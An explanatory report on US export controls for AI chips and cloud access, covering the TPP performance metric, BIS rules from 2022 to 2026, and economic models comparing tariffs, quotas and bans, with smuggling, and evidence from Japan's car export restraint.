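# Quotas, tariffs and bans as controls on AI chip exports and cloud access

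## AI chips and the ways a government can restrict their trade

Export controls on AI chips limit which foreign buyers may obtain the processors used for advanced artificial intelligence. The United States introduced its first broad set in October 2022, aimed mainly at China, and has revised it many times since. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, administers these controls. A government can ban chip sales, cap their quantity or impose a charge on them. Customers can also rent chips remotely from a data center in another country, so the government has to decide whether to apply the same limits to rentals.

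### What an AI chip does, and who makes it

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centers. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), a design that began in computer graphics. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that GPUs came to be used for AI because AI work consists mainly of multiplying matrices and vectors, and a GPU can do many of these multiplications at once. The American company Nvidia dominates the market. The debate over controls often concerns its H100, H200 and B300 chips, and the H20, a weaker model it designed for export to China.

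A limit on quantity can make sense for AI chips because large developers need so many of them. A few dozen smuggled H100s would help such a developer far less than a hundred thousand would. According to figures in Del Sozzo and colleagues, the computing demand of large AI models doubles every 6 to 10 months, while the speed of Nvidia's data center chips in 16-bit arithmetic doubles about every 17 months. Developers have to make up the difference largely by buying more chips, connecting them in clusters and running them for longer. After training, the number of chips also limits how many users a model can serve at once.

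Very few companies can make these chips. Nvidia designs them and pays TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to produce them on processes tailored to Nvidia's products. High-bandwidth memory, the fast stacked memory that sits beside the processor, comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. According to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, older and newer Nvidia chips compete for much of the same memory, logic and packaging capacity, so when supply is tight, a chip made for China can mean one fewer for another buyer. Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, had 5.3% of Nvidia's production capacity in 2025 and will have 2.2% in 2027, according to an estimate cited by Del Sozzo and colleagues.

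*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power, or "compute", easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply a chip, whereas anyone with a copy of an algorithm can pass it on. Regulators can also count operations per second. All of this depends on manufacturing being concentrated, and Ansari thinks the period in which it will stay concentrated is getting shorter. Del Sozzo and colleagues are more skeptical. They point out that Britain's restrictions on exporting textile machinery during the industrial revolution failed to keep the technology from the United States and continental Europe, and that Chinese memory producers are catching up quickly.

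### Total processing performance

To restrict chips by power, a regulator needs a unit. The US unit is total processing performance (TPP), which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) defines as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes the 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. If a chip has several processing units, their values are added together, and if it can work in several number formats, the highest result counts. The main control threshold is 4,800 per chip, which a chip reaches with 300 trillion operations per second at 16 bits or 600 trillion at 8 bits.

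For the H100, the advertised speed must first be halved. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. This figure already includes the factor of 2, but it assumes "sparsity", a shortcut by which the chip skips zeros in the data. BIS counts performance without the shortcut. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page, a specification sheet for users of its computing cluster, lists the values without sparsity as half as large. The result is therefore 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. The 8-bit format gives the same result, since its speed without sparsity is 1,979 trillion (1,979 × 8).

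Dividing a TPP figure by 15,800 therefore converts it to H100 equivalents. The remote-access rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of 12 million TPP, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, a small-order allowance that has since lapsed, let a single recipient receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year. The H20 and B300 values below follow from the performance ratios that Del Sozzo and colleagues report.

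| Item | TPP | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | about 2,400 | 0.15 |
| Main control threshold, per chip | 4,800 | 0.3 |
| H100 or H200 | about 15,800 | 1 |
| B300 | about 56,000 | 3.5 |
| Remote-access threshold, 2026 | 12,000,000 | about 760 |
| Former small-order allowance, per year | 26,900,000 | about 1,700 |

TPP measures arithmetic performance but not memory. The H200 is essentially an H100 with more memory and has the same TPP. IFP's *The H20 Problem* reports that the H20 outperforms the H100 by 20% at inference (running a finished model) with about 15% of the TPP. A cap measured in TPP would therefore badly understate how useful a shipment of H20s is to a company that mostly runs models for users. BIS supplements TPP with performance density (TPP divided by chip area), which makes it harder for a designer to avoid the threshold by selling several small chips instead of one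 large one. Some of its newer rules also limit memory bandwidth.

### Ban, cap, tariff and license

A ban prohibits sales. The term also covers a license requirement with a presumption of denial, since few applicants will get through. A cap, or quota, limits the quantity sold, measured in chips or in total processing performance (TPP). A tariff is a charge the government collects on each unit traded, whether at import, at export or as a share of the seller's revenue. A cap and a tariff can reduce sales by the same amount but differ in who receives the extra money from the higher price.

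A license is permission for a particular export. Licensing is a procedure rather than a fourth instrument alongside quotas, tariffs and bans, because its effect depends on how officials decide the applications. If they refuse nearly all of them, the license requirement works as a ban. If they approve sales up to some total, it works as a quota, and if they approve anyone who pays a fee, it works as a tariff.

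The United States has used bans, quotas and tariffs. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) kept the presumption of denial for the most powerful chips bound for China but moved the H200 and its equivalents to case-by-case review, on the condition that shipments of a product to China and Macau stay at or below half of what US customers have received. BIS therefore runs both a ban and a cap, and a chip's TPP helps determine which one applies. The regulations, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, also generally limit the quantity under each license to the amount on the buyer's purchase order. Mayer Brown's *Administration Policies on Advanced AI Chips Codified, with Reverberations Across AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes a separate 25% tariff on covered chips that enter the United States on their way to customers elsewhere. The earlier AI Diffusion Rule of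 January 2025 used different instruments for different countries. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* summarizes it as chip caps for most of the world and a prohibition for arms-embargoed states, all within one licensing system.

A rule's text may be a poor guide to how many chips will be sold. BIS predicted that case-by-case review would bring in only about 100 more license applications a year. Yet in November 2026 a House committee said that the government had approved the sale of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China in six months, according to CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). Classifying the policy therefore requires looking at the approvals as well as the regulation.

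### BIS and the reach of US rules

BIS draws its authority from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It keeps a list of controlled goods, on which AI chips have the code 3A090, and sorts countries into groups that determine where a license is necessary. Group D:5 contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and BIS usually treats Macau the same way. D:1 and D:4 cover countries that raise other security or missile concerns. A company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China can count as Chinese wherever it operates. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS also claims authority over goods made abroad with certain US technology, software or equipment, including advanced chips from TSMC's factories in Taiwan. A separate test, called *de minimis*, covers foreign products containing more than a set share of controlled US content. BIS has applied these controls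 to Chinese designs too. In May 2025, according to the law firm O'Melveny, it warned that any use of Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D chips risked violating US export controls. Until recently, the controls were weakest on rented access to chips, and BIS (2026) presented its November rule as a way to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

### Five goals

Whether a given instrument works depends on what it is for, and supporters of compute controls have at least five different purposes in mind.

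The most familiar aim is a lead in total computing power. In a September 2022 speech recounted by The Wire China, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of China was no longer enough and that "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." IFP estimates that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would hold 21 to 49 times as much of the AI compute produced in 2026 as China would, and that unrestricted H200 sales would shrink the ratio to between 6.7 and 1.2. The ranges are wide because they depend on Chinese demand and on the number format used to rate Nvidia's newest chips. BIS's aim in January 2026 was much more modest than Sullivan's. Its conditions were meant to ensure that China's computing capabilities do not exceed those of the United States.

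A government might instead allow many chips abroad but limit how many can be gathered in one place, because the largest training runs need large clusters. The 2022 rule included such a limit. According to KPMG, it defined a supercomputer as a system with 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance or 200 of 32-bit performance within 41,600 cubic feet, a cube about 35 feet on a side. (A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second.) The 2026 remote-access rule drops the volume limit and counts the chips serving Chinese customers across data centers that work together over a network. That seems the better test because developers are learning to split training between sites, though it is surely harder to check from outside.

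A separate goal is to deny chips to particular users. BIS maintains an Entity List of companies that need a license for US goods, and its January 2026 rule requires applicants to name remote users from China and six other countries. This goal can conflict with a cap. According to CNA, the approvals that the House committee described included shipments to firms on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military-backed companies, and a limit on total sales would not prevent such shipments.

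The fourth goal is knowing where the chips are. IFP has proposed that BIS encourage the industry to build in geolocation, so that a chip sent to a risky destination can report its position. Ansari says regulators could already use cloud companies' billing and usage records. Meters on the chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and it would take another four years before enough chips carried them. Licensed sales create a record of purchase orders and named recipients, which smuggling does not.

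Some people also want controls now to prepare for international limits later. Ansari surveys proposals for an agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a chip agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and a "pause button" for global compute. All of them assume governments can count chips and verify what other countries do with them. Ansari finds that the methods a treaty would need most are the least mature. For people with this goal, a control that produces reliable records may be more useful than a stricter one that leads people to trade chips secretly.

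### US measures, October 2022 to November 2026

Caixin's *Export Restriction Timeline* (2025) and the Federal Register (2023) record the early measures. The later entries draw mostly on BIS notices and the law firms already named.

- October 7, 2022: BIS restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China.
- October 2023: BIS widens the chip controls.
- October 2024: BIS opens its program for preapproved buyers to data centers, as described in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Expanding Validated End-User Program to Include AI Data Centers* (2024).
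- December 2024: BIS adds controls on high-bandwidth memory.
- January 15, 2025: BIS publishes the AI Diffusion Rule.
- January 16, 2025: BIS publishes due diligence rules for chip manufacturers and packagers.
- April 2025: The government halts H20 exports to China.
- May 2025: BIS announces that it will not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: The government lets H20 sales resume, as reported by Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.
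- August 2025: Nvidia and its rival AMD agree to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China.
- November 10, 2025: A one-year pause begins for controls on affiliates of listed companies, under BIS's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025).
- December 2025: President Trump approves H200 sales to China with a 25% fee.
- January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of H200 licenses, and a 25% tariff on chips bound for foreign customers accompanies it.
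- May 31, 2026: BIS issues guidance on sales to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese firms, the subject of Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026).
- November 19, 2026: The remote-access rule takes effect and formally repeals most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

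## How a tariff, a quota and a ban work in theory

Economists were comparing tariffs, quotas and bans long before AI chips existed, mostly for ordinary imports and illegal drugs. This section works through their main results using one small market, with invented numbers that are not estimates of the real chip trade.

### A cap and a tariff with the same effect

Suppose a country buys all its AI chips from abroad. The price P is in thousands of dollars per chip and the quantity Q is in thousands of chips a year, so P × Q comes out in millions of dollars. From here on, "300 chips" means 300,000 and "a price of 70" means $70,000. Demand in the country is:

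P = 100 − Q/10

Foreign sellers will supply any number of chips at the world price of 30. Under free trade the country therefore buys 700.

Now the exporting government caps sales at 300. Buyers bid against each other until the price reaches 100 − 300/10 = 70. A chip still costs only 30 to supply, so somebody earns a quota rent of 40 on each of the 300, or $12 billion in total. If the government instead charges a tariff of 40, the price and the number sold are the same, but the government collects the $12 billion as revenue. In both cases, buyers go without 400 chips that were worth on average 20 more to them than they cost to supply, so $8 billion of value is lost and goes to nobody. A ban is a cap of zero, and a tariff of 70 or more would have the same effect because nobody will pay more than 100.

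Economists call this the equivalence of tariffs and quotas, after a 1965 analysis by the trade economist Jagdish Bhagwati. It holds if many sellers and buyers compete, the government knows the demand curve and nobody smuggles, but none of these conditions is safe to assume for AI chips.

### Who receives the rent

Even where equivalence holds, who gets the $12 billion depends on how the government allocates the licenses. If it gives them to sellers, they can charge 70 and keep the rent. If it gives them to buyers, the buyers pay 30 for chips worth 70, so under an export control the rent goes to the country the government wanted to restrict. If it auctions them competitively, bidders will pay up to 40 for the right to trade one chip, so the rent goes to the treasury.

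In import policy, the usual complaint is that foreign sellers keep the rent from a restriction. Under a voluntary export restraint, an exporting country limits its own sales at the importer's request, and its companies collect the higher price. Krishna (1989) recounts in *The Case of the Vanishing Revenues* that American critics in the 1980s wanted Washington to auction import licenses instead. An exporting government has less reason to object to sellers keeping the rent if they are its own companies.

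The rent may also go to waste. The economist Anne Krueger pointed out in 1974 that firms will spend real resources competing for valuable licenses. They hire lobbyists, or build unneeded factories when officials hand out licenses in proportion to capacity. If each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends, ten identical firms will together spend 90% of the rent, or $10.8 billion here. That raises the cost of the cap from $8 billion to almost $19 billion. This waste depends on officials having discretion and on firms being free to compete. An auction turns the spending into revenue, although companies may still lobby over the size of the cap.

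### A dominant seller

The assumption of many competing sellers is the hardest to defend, given Nvidia's position. Suppose one company supplies the whole market at a cost of 30 per chip and can charge this country a different price from others. To sell one more chip, it must lower its price on all of them, so an extra sale adds only 100 − Q/5 to its revenue. The company maximizes its profit where this equals its cost, at 350 chips and a price of 65, so it restricts sales even without a government control.

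A cap of 300 now changes little. The company raises its price from 65 to 70, and its profit falls from $12.25 billion to $12 billion. If the government auctions import licenses to buyers, it collects nothing, because a license only gives its holder the right to pay 70 for a chip that is worth 70. A tariff of 10 would also cut sales to 300, but would raise $3 billion. Bhagwati's follow-up article, *More on the Equivalence of Tariffs and Quotas* (1968), describes this case, in which a quota under monopoly supply implies a tariff of zero, but a higher tariff would be needed to limit imports to the same amount.

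Krishna shows that the license can stay worthless even when traders can move goods between countries, which one would expect to hold the seller's price down. In one of her examples, the home and foreign markets are the same size, a 1% rise in price cuts sales by 3% in both, and a license is worth nothing unless the quota is below one eighth of free-trade imports. She concludes that forecasts of several billion dollars a year from auctioning US import quotas, which assumed perfect competition, may have been far too high. She still expects some revenue in practice, since a license has some value as an option when demand is uncertain.

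A government facing a dominant seller will probably do better to charge the seller than to auction licenses to its customers. Taking a share of the seller's revenue can also raise more than a fixed tariff. If the government takes 25% of revenue in the invented market, the company again chooses to sell 300 chips at 70, but the government receives $5.25 billion instead of the $3 billion from a fixed tariff of 10. The seller's response also depends on what it believes about policy. Sweeney, Tower and Willett (1977) found that tariffs and quotas become equivalent again if a monopolist realizes that the government is using trade policy to pursue wider goals and does not value the restriction for its own sake.

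### Changes in demand and in the product

Kreinin (1970), in *More On The Equivalence Of Tariffs And Quotas*, argued that economists had put too much weight on monopoly. Even in a competitive market, a tariff and a quota have different effects as soon as demand changes. Suppose demand for AI grows and the demand curve becomes P = 120 − Q/10. Under the quota, sales stay at 300 while the price rises to 90 and the rent to $18 billion. Under the tariff, the price stays at 70 and sales rise to 500. With computing demand growing as fast as it has, a tariff will soon let through far more chips than officials planned unless they keep raising it.

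Trade controls can also change which chips people buy. *Monopoly Power in Domestic Production, Smuggling, and the Non-Equivalence Between Tariffs and Quotas* lists earlier work in which trade instruments differ in their effect on the quality of imports. A seller with only 300 licenses will use them for the models with the largest margin, which are likely to be the most powerful ones the rules allow. A fixed charge per chip also favors expensive models, because it raises their price by a smaller percentage, but a charge set as a percentage of the price does not. Setting the cap in TPP rather than in number of chips removes much of the seller's incentive to favor powerful models, but only to the extent that TPP reflects how useful a chip is.

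### Smugglers

Suppose now that smugglers will supply S chips at a price of:

P = 50 + S/10

The cheapest smuggled chip costs 50, compared with 30 for a legal one, because the smuggler has to pay middlemen, buy false papers and risk seizure. The cost of a smuggled chip rises with volume as the easy routes fill up.

Under a ban, smugglers supply all the chips. At a price of P, buyers want 1,000 − 10P chips and smugglers offer 10P − 500, so the market settles at a price of 75 and a quantity of 250. The ban still keeps out 450 of the 700 chips. Buyers pay $11.25 billion more than the chips would cost at the world price. About $3.1 billion of that is profit for smugglers, and the other $8.1 billion covers the extra costs of smuggling.

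For a legal quantity L, total supply is L + 10P − 500. Setting this equal to demand gives:

price = 75 − L/20

total = 250 + L/2

smuggled = 250 − L/2

These hold for L up to 500, where the price has fallen to 50 and smuggling stops. Each additional legal chip replaces half a smuggled one, so the displacement rate is one half. If the cap is 300, a total of 400 chips enter, 100 of them smuggled, at a price of 60. The rent falls to $9 billion.

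The displacement rate of one half comes from the slopes I chose for the two curves. If a price rise of 1 leads smugglers to offer s more chips and buyers to want d fewer, the rate is s/(s + d), which here is 10/(10 + 10).

If smugglers could supply any number of chips at a constant cost, each chip sold legally under a cap would replace a smuggled one, and the total supply would not rise until legal sales had replaced all the smuggled chips. If smugglers could supply only a fixed number, each legal chip would add to the total.

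With a tariff of 40, the legal price is 70 and buyers want 300 chips, as before. But smugglers can supply 200 of these for 70 or less, so legal sales fall to 100 and revenue to $4 billion. If smuggling gets cheaper by 5, 300 chips still arrive under the tariff, 250 of them smuggled, while the total under the cap rises from 400 to 425. As long as some legal trade survives, a tariff fixes the price and therefore the total, and smuggling reduces revenue, whereas a cap fixes only the number of chips sold legally. A government that mainly wants to know where the chips are would dislike the tariff's result, since two thirds of them arrive without records even before smuggling gets cheaper.

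### Legal trade as cover

Legal trade competes with smuggling, as the calculation so far assumes, but it can also help smugglers. When some chips are legal, an inspector who finds one can no longer assume that it is contraband, and a company with real invoices can add false ones. Suppose this lowers smugglers' costs by 10, so that their supply becomes P = 40 + S/10. Under the cap of 300, total imports are then 450 chips, 150 of them smuggled, and the rent falls to $7.5 billion.

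| Policy | Legal | Smuggled | Total | Price | Rent or revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free trade | 700 | 0 | 700 | 30 | none |
| Cap of 300, no smuggling | 300 | 0 | 300 | 70 | $12bn |
| Tariff of 40, no smuggling | 300 | 0 | 300 | 70 | $12bn |
| Ban with smuggling | 0 | 250 | 250 | 75 | none |
| Cap of 300 with smuggling | 300 | 100 | 400 | 60 | $9bn |
| Tariff of 40 with smuggling | 100 | 200 | 300 | 70 | $4bn |
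| Cap of 300 with camouflage | 300 | 150 | 450 | 55 | $7.5bn |

With camouflage, the total is 300 + L/2. If the first legal shipments bring the full cost saving, a cap below 100 leads to more smuggling than a ban. Above 100, displacement outweighs camouflage and there is less smuggling than under a ban, though the reduction is smaller than it would be without camouflage.

The early theory left this out. *A Theoretical Analysis of Smuggling* (Bhagwati and Hansen, 1973) assumes that the smuggler avoids the tariff but bears a real cost, such as a longer route, and that this cost does not depend on the volume of legal trade. It finds that smuggling often does not benefit a small country, contrary to the common view that it must because it undermines a harmful tariff. Where smuggled and legal goods sell side by side, the price stays at the tariff level and buyers gain nothing. In the invented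 market, smuggling under the tariff costs the government $8 billion in revenue, of which smugglers keep $2 billion and spend $6 billion on evasion.

Under a quota or a ban, unlike a tariff, smuggling lowers the price and can leave the country better off. In *Is smuggling welfare-improving?*, Metivier and Bouet estimated that smugglers brought between 4,668 and 10,232 metric tons of Mexican avocados a year into Costa Rica despite its ban, up to four times local production, and that the country was better off than if the ban had held. All these models count only economic gains, whereas a government that restricts chips on security grounds regards the additional supply itself as the harm.

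*A Theory of Smuggling with Application to Indonesia* (Pitt, 1979) treats legal trade as cover for smuggling, to explain a pattern that older models could not. Between 1955 and 1964, Indonesian traders paid on average almost 37% more for rubber at home than they could earn by exporting it legally. Yet they kept exporting some of it legally, apparently at a loss. Pitt argued that much smuggling took place in daylight at official ports, where traders misstated the weight or grade of their cargo, and that a trader who declared no exports would have attracted attention.

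He wrote this as a smuggling function, g(ℓ, s), which gives the smuggled quantity that gets through when a firm trades ℓ units legally and commits s units to smuggling. More legal trade never reduces this quantity and may raise it, so firms will sell legally at a loss as long as the cover this gives their smuggling is worth it. In this model, perfect enforcement may not maximize tariff revenue, because smuggling raises the price paid to producers, who may then produce so much more that legal exports grow too.

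Pitt assumes competing, identical firms that each trade both legally and illegally. The assumption that each firm does both matters for chips, because if the licensed buyers are a few closely watched cloud companies and the smugglers are unrelated traders, the cloud companies' paperwork may give the smugglers little cover. Thursby, Jensen and Thursby (1991), in *Smuggling, Camouflaging, and Market Structure*, allow for a limited number of competitors, some of which smuggle while others may not. In their model, camouflage pushes the market price below what it would be if all sales were legal. Whether this makes society better off depends on how strongly firms compete, and stricter enforcement can make society worse off. They found the model consistent with evidence on cigarettes.

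### Fixing the price or fixing the quantity

A government that charges 40 in order to sell 300 chips is relying on its estimate of demand. Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities*, a 1974 article, worked out which instrument does less damage when such an estimate is wrong:

Δ = σ²B″/(2C″²) + σ²/(2C″)

Weitzman writes the formula for something desirable, such as clean air instead of pollution. Here that is q, the number of chips withheld out of the 700 that the country would buy under free trade. The symbols then mean the following:

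- B(q) is the benefit of withholding q chips, meaning the harm avoided. B″ is the slope of the marginal benefit. It is negative if each further chip withheld prevents less harm than the one before.
- C(q) is the cost of withholding them, meaning the value to buyers above the world price. C″ is the slope of the marginal cost, and is positive.
- σ² is the variance of the government's error about marginal cost, which here is its error about what buyers would pay.
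- Δ is the expected advantage of setting a price over setting a quantity. A positive value favors the tariff and a negative one the cap.

Δ has the same sign as C″ + B″. The tariff is better than the cap when the harm from an additional chip changes slowly with quantity, and worse when it changes quickly.

Ignoring smuggling for now, suppose the demand curve starts at either 90 or 110, with equal probability, instead of at 100, so σ² = 100. Each thousand chips withheld raises the price by 0.1, so C″ = 0.1. The tariff of 40 leads to sales of 200,000 or 400,000 chips, while the cap holds sales at 300,000. Suppose also that one more chip does 40 of harm when sales total 300,000, which makes 300,000 the right target on average.

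If harm per chip rises gradually, from 38 at a total of 200 to 42 at a total of 400, B″ is −0.02 and Δ is 400, so the tariff is better by $400 million. When demand turns out high, buyers gain more from the additional chips than the harm those chips do. If harm per chip rises from 10 to 70 over the same range, B″ is −0.3 and Δ is −1,000, so the cap is better by $1 billion. The two instruments perform equally well when harm rises as steeply as demand falls.

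Harm that jumps at a threshold is the extreme case. Suppose the country can build a decisive military system once it has more than 350 chips, and that this would do $30 billion of harm to the exporter. The country would cross that line half the time under the tariff, for an expected loss of $15 billion, and never under the cap. The formula cannot give this figure directly because it is a local approximation for smooth curves. But Weitzman does discuss kinks like this one, such as the level of defense that just neutralizes an opponent's offense, and he thought it unwise to "fool around" with prices in such cases.

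Weitzman's formula also assumes that errors about cost and benefit are unrelated, but for AI chips they may well be related. A new training method could make each chip both more valuable to its buyers and more dangerous to the exporter, and a tariff would then let through more chips when they did the most harm. Weitzman shows that such a positive correlation favors quantity controls. In *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, Weitzman (2019) finds that the basic rule does extend to several governments that regulate strategically, if their uncertainties are independent.

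Another assumption is that the government can enforce the quantity it sets. With the smugglers back in the market, 350 chips enter under a cap of 300 when demand is low, and 450 when it is high. The swing is half as large as under the tariff, but the cap no longer guarantees a limit on the total.

### When a ban is the best cap

The government should therefore compare a threshold with the total, not with the legal quantity. To keep the total at or below 350 under average demand, it sets 250 + L/2 = 350, which gives a cap of 200. With camouflage, the equation becomes 300 + L/2 = 350 and the cap falls to 100. If the threshold is between 250 and 300, any legal trade that brings the full camouflage effect will exceed it, so the best cap is zero. If the threshold is below 250, even a ban fails, and only enforcement that raises smugglers' costs can reduce the total further.

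A ban can also be best without a threshold. Suppose each chip does the same harm, h, and the exporting country keeps the whole rent. Without camouflage, the first legal chip earns 75 − 30 = 45 and adds half a chip to the total. Allowing it makes sense if h/2 is less than 45, so a ban is best once the harm exceeds 90 per chip. Camouflage lowers this figure a great deal. Opening legal trade now adds 50 smuggled chips at once, and the rent has to make up for them. The exporter's net result is:

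L(40 − L/20) − h(300 + L/2)

The best cap is L = 400 − 5h, and it beats a ban only if h is below 40. At h = 40, the best cap is 200, which earns $6 billion and does $16 billion of harm. The net loss of $10 billion equals the harm under a ban. The smugglers' cost saving of 10 lowers the break-even harm from 90 to 40.

How the rent is divided matters just as much. If buyers receive the licenses for free, the exporting country earns nothing, so in this calculation a ban is better if the exports do any harm at all. The calculation leaves out the cost of enforcement, which is the starting point for the strongest theoretical case against bans.

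### Taxing a good or prohibiting it

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, argue that comparisons such as Weitzman's go wrong because they ignore what enforcement costs. Their example is drugs. A prohibition works by making supply more expensive, and under competition the price of an illegal good settles at:

P = (c + A)(1 + θ) + θF

Here c is the cost of supplying the good legally, A is the supplier's spending per unit on avoiding detection, θ is the odds of being caught (the probability of being caught divided by the probability of not being caught) and F is the penalty per unit, on top of losing the goods. With a legal cost of 30, 10 spent on avoidance, a 20% chance of being caught and a penalty of 100, the price is 40 × 1.25 + 0.25 × 100 = 75, which happens to match the price under the ban in the invented market. If legal trade lowered the chance of being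 caught to about 15%, the price would fall to 65, so the camouflage effect of 10 used above does not require a large change in detection.

Becker and colleagues then compare the ban with a tax. If the government keeps the same threat against smugglers, a smuggled chip still costs 75. If it also allows legal sales with a tariff just under 45, legal chips cost slightly less than smuggled ones, and the smugglers lose their customers. Buyers still take about 250, and the government collects about $11.25 billion that would have gone to smuggling costs and penalties under the ban. It also has almost no smugglers left to catch. On these assumptions, a tax can achieve any reduction that a ban can, at lower cost.

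The result depends heavily on all suppliers having the same costs. With the rising supply curve used earlier, a tariff just under 45 would leave smugglers supplying nearly all 250 chips, because most of them can supply for less than 75. The proof also assumes that the government can choose the punishment for evasion, which is difficult if the smugglers live in a country that welcomes the chips. It further assumes that illegality itself does not reduce demand much, which seems doubtful for chips, since a large company with foreign investors may refuse contraband at any price. Becker and colleagues mention an opposing argument by the economists Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer, who thought quantity limits could be easier to enforce because finding the goods is itself likely to be evidence of a crime. A cap or a tariff gives up part of this advantage because it leaves some chips legal.

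The cost of a stricter ban depends on how strongly buyers react to price. If smuggling costs rise by 10% and buyers cut purchases by only 5%, which is about the response the paper reports for drugs, total spending on the illegal good rises and draws more resources into the trade. At a price of 75 in the invented market, a 10% price increase cuts purchases by 30%, and spending falls from $18.75 billion to about $14.4 billion, so stricter enforcement would shrink this black market. Whether real demand for chips is as responsive at high prices is an empirical question.

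Becker and colleagues also count the resources that suppliers waste as a loss to society, but a government trying to slow a rival may not mind if the rival's companies waste money. Their model does support prohibition when an additional unit does more harm than good, even after counting its value to the user. The best legal quantity is then zero.

### Goods with civilian and military uses

Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, apply the logic of a corrective tax to dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Their governments care about household consumption and about the strength of their own military relative to a rival's. The best policy is usually an export tax. Leaving aside the part that exploits the exporter's market power, and assuming that the importer charges no tariff, their formula comes down to roughly:

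tax as a share of the final price = (w × m − r)/σ

In this version, w is the weight on the military contest, m is the share of sales that ends up with the foreign military, directly or inside other products, and r is the share that returns home inside imported goods. The symbol σ measures how easily buyers can switch to other suppliers. In the paper's example of US chips sold to China, 20 cents of each dollar goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents comes back in electronics. With σ = 2 and w = 1, the tax is 5% of the price. With w = 10 it is 95%, which is close to a ban. If China can easily replace American chips with its own, σ is higher and the tax should be lower, because it does less to hold back China's military.

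In this model, a ban is the best choice only as a substitute for the ideal tax, when governments must choose between no restriction and a complete one. In that case, they should ban the good if the ideal tax would be high enough. Alekseev and Lin suggest that this may be the right way to interpret the bans we observe.

They also simulate a conflict between the United States and China. Shipping goods through third countries halves the effect of trade policy, while joint action by the Western coalition makes US export policy much more powerful. Industrial policy at home has five times the effect of trade policy, because most military production relies on domestic suppliers. In their model, chips matter through what armed forces buy. If the danger comes instead from a civilian company training a very capable AI model, the military's share of purchases would be a poor measure of the harm, and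 a tax based on it would probably be too low.

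## Export quotas on Japanese cars and Chinese clothing

Japan's limit on car exports to the United States and the limits on Chinese clothing under the Multi-Fibre Arrangement, two large quota systems from the late twentieth century, provide evidence on the theory. In both, the importing countries wanted the restriction to protect their own factories, while the exporting country issued the licenses. Chip controls have a different purpose, and a country that restricts chip exports intends some of the kinds of losses to importers that economists count in these cases. The way sellers responded to the quotas is probably a better guide to the effects of chip controls than those losses are.

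### Japan's limit on car exports

American buyers turned to small, economical cars after the oil crises of the 1970s, which Japanese companies were good at making. *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017) reports that imports rose from 13.8% of the US car market in 1974 to 26.2% in 1980. The three big Detroit companies lost more than $4 billion in 1980. City Journal's *Lessons from Protectionism Past* recounts that members of both parties in Congress were ready to legislate a quota. In April 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) agreed to limit exports itself.

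MITI allowed 1.68 million cars in the first year, compared with exports of 1.82 million in 1980, and kept that limit for two more years. It then raised the limit to 1.85 million and, in 1985, to 2.3 million. President Reagan stopped asking for the restraint in March 1985, but MITI feared new trade disputes and kept it in place until March 1994.

The ministry divided the total among the companies, loosely according to their existing market shares, and required monthly reports from them. This seems to have been enough, since there were so few exporters and cars are too large to hide. Imports went noticeably over the limit only once, by 4% in 1985.

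The limit's effect on prices is harder to establish. The economists Steven Berry, James Levinsohn and Ariel Pakes published the best-known estimate in 1999, and *Structural Econometrics in Industrial Organization* (Rysman 2009) reproduces its main results. The three economists used 2,217 observations of car models on sale in the United States between 1971 and 1990 to estimate how much buyers with different tastes would pay for size, power, air conditioning and fuel economy. They then inferred what each car cost to make, assuming that each company sets its prices to maximize profit given its rivals' prices. From this they calculated how large a tax on each Japanese import would have led to the prices buyers actually paid. The limits below include utility vehicles and shipments to Puerto Rico.

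| Year from April | Limit (millions) | Imports (millions) | Equivalent tax per car | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 1.83 | 1.83 | −$85 | $187 |
| 1982 | 1.83 | 1.83 | −$22 | $228 |
| 1983 | 1.83 | 1.85 | $1 | $248 |
| 1984 | 2.02 | 2.03 | $403 | $245 |
| 1985 | 2.51 | 2.61 | $361 | $303 |
| 1986 | 2.51 | 2.52 | $675 | $307 |
| 1987 | 2.51 | 2.38 | $1,558 | $353 |
| 1988 | 2.51 | 2.12 | $1,490 | $379 |
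| 1989 | 2.51 | 2.02 | $1,277 | $458 |
| 1990 | 2.51 | 1.91 | $1,063 | $469 |

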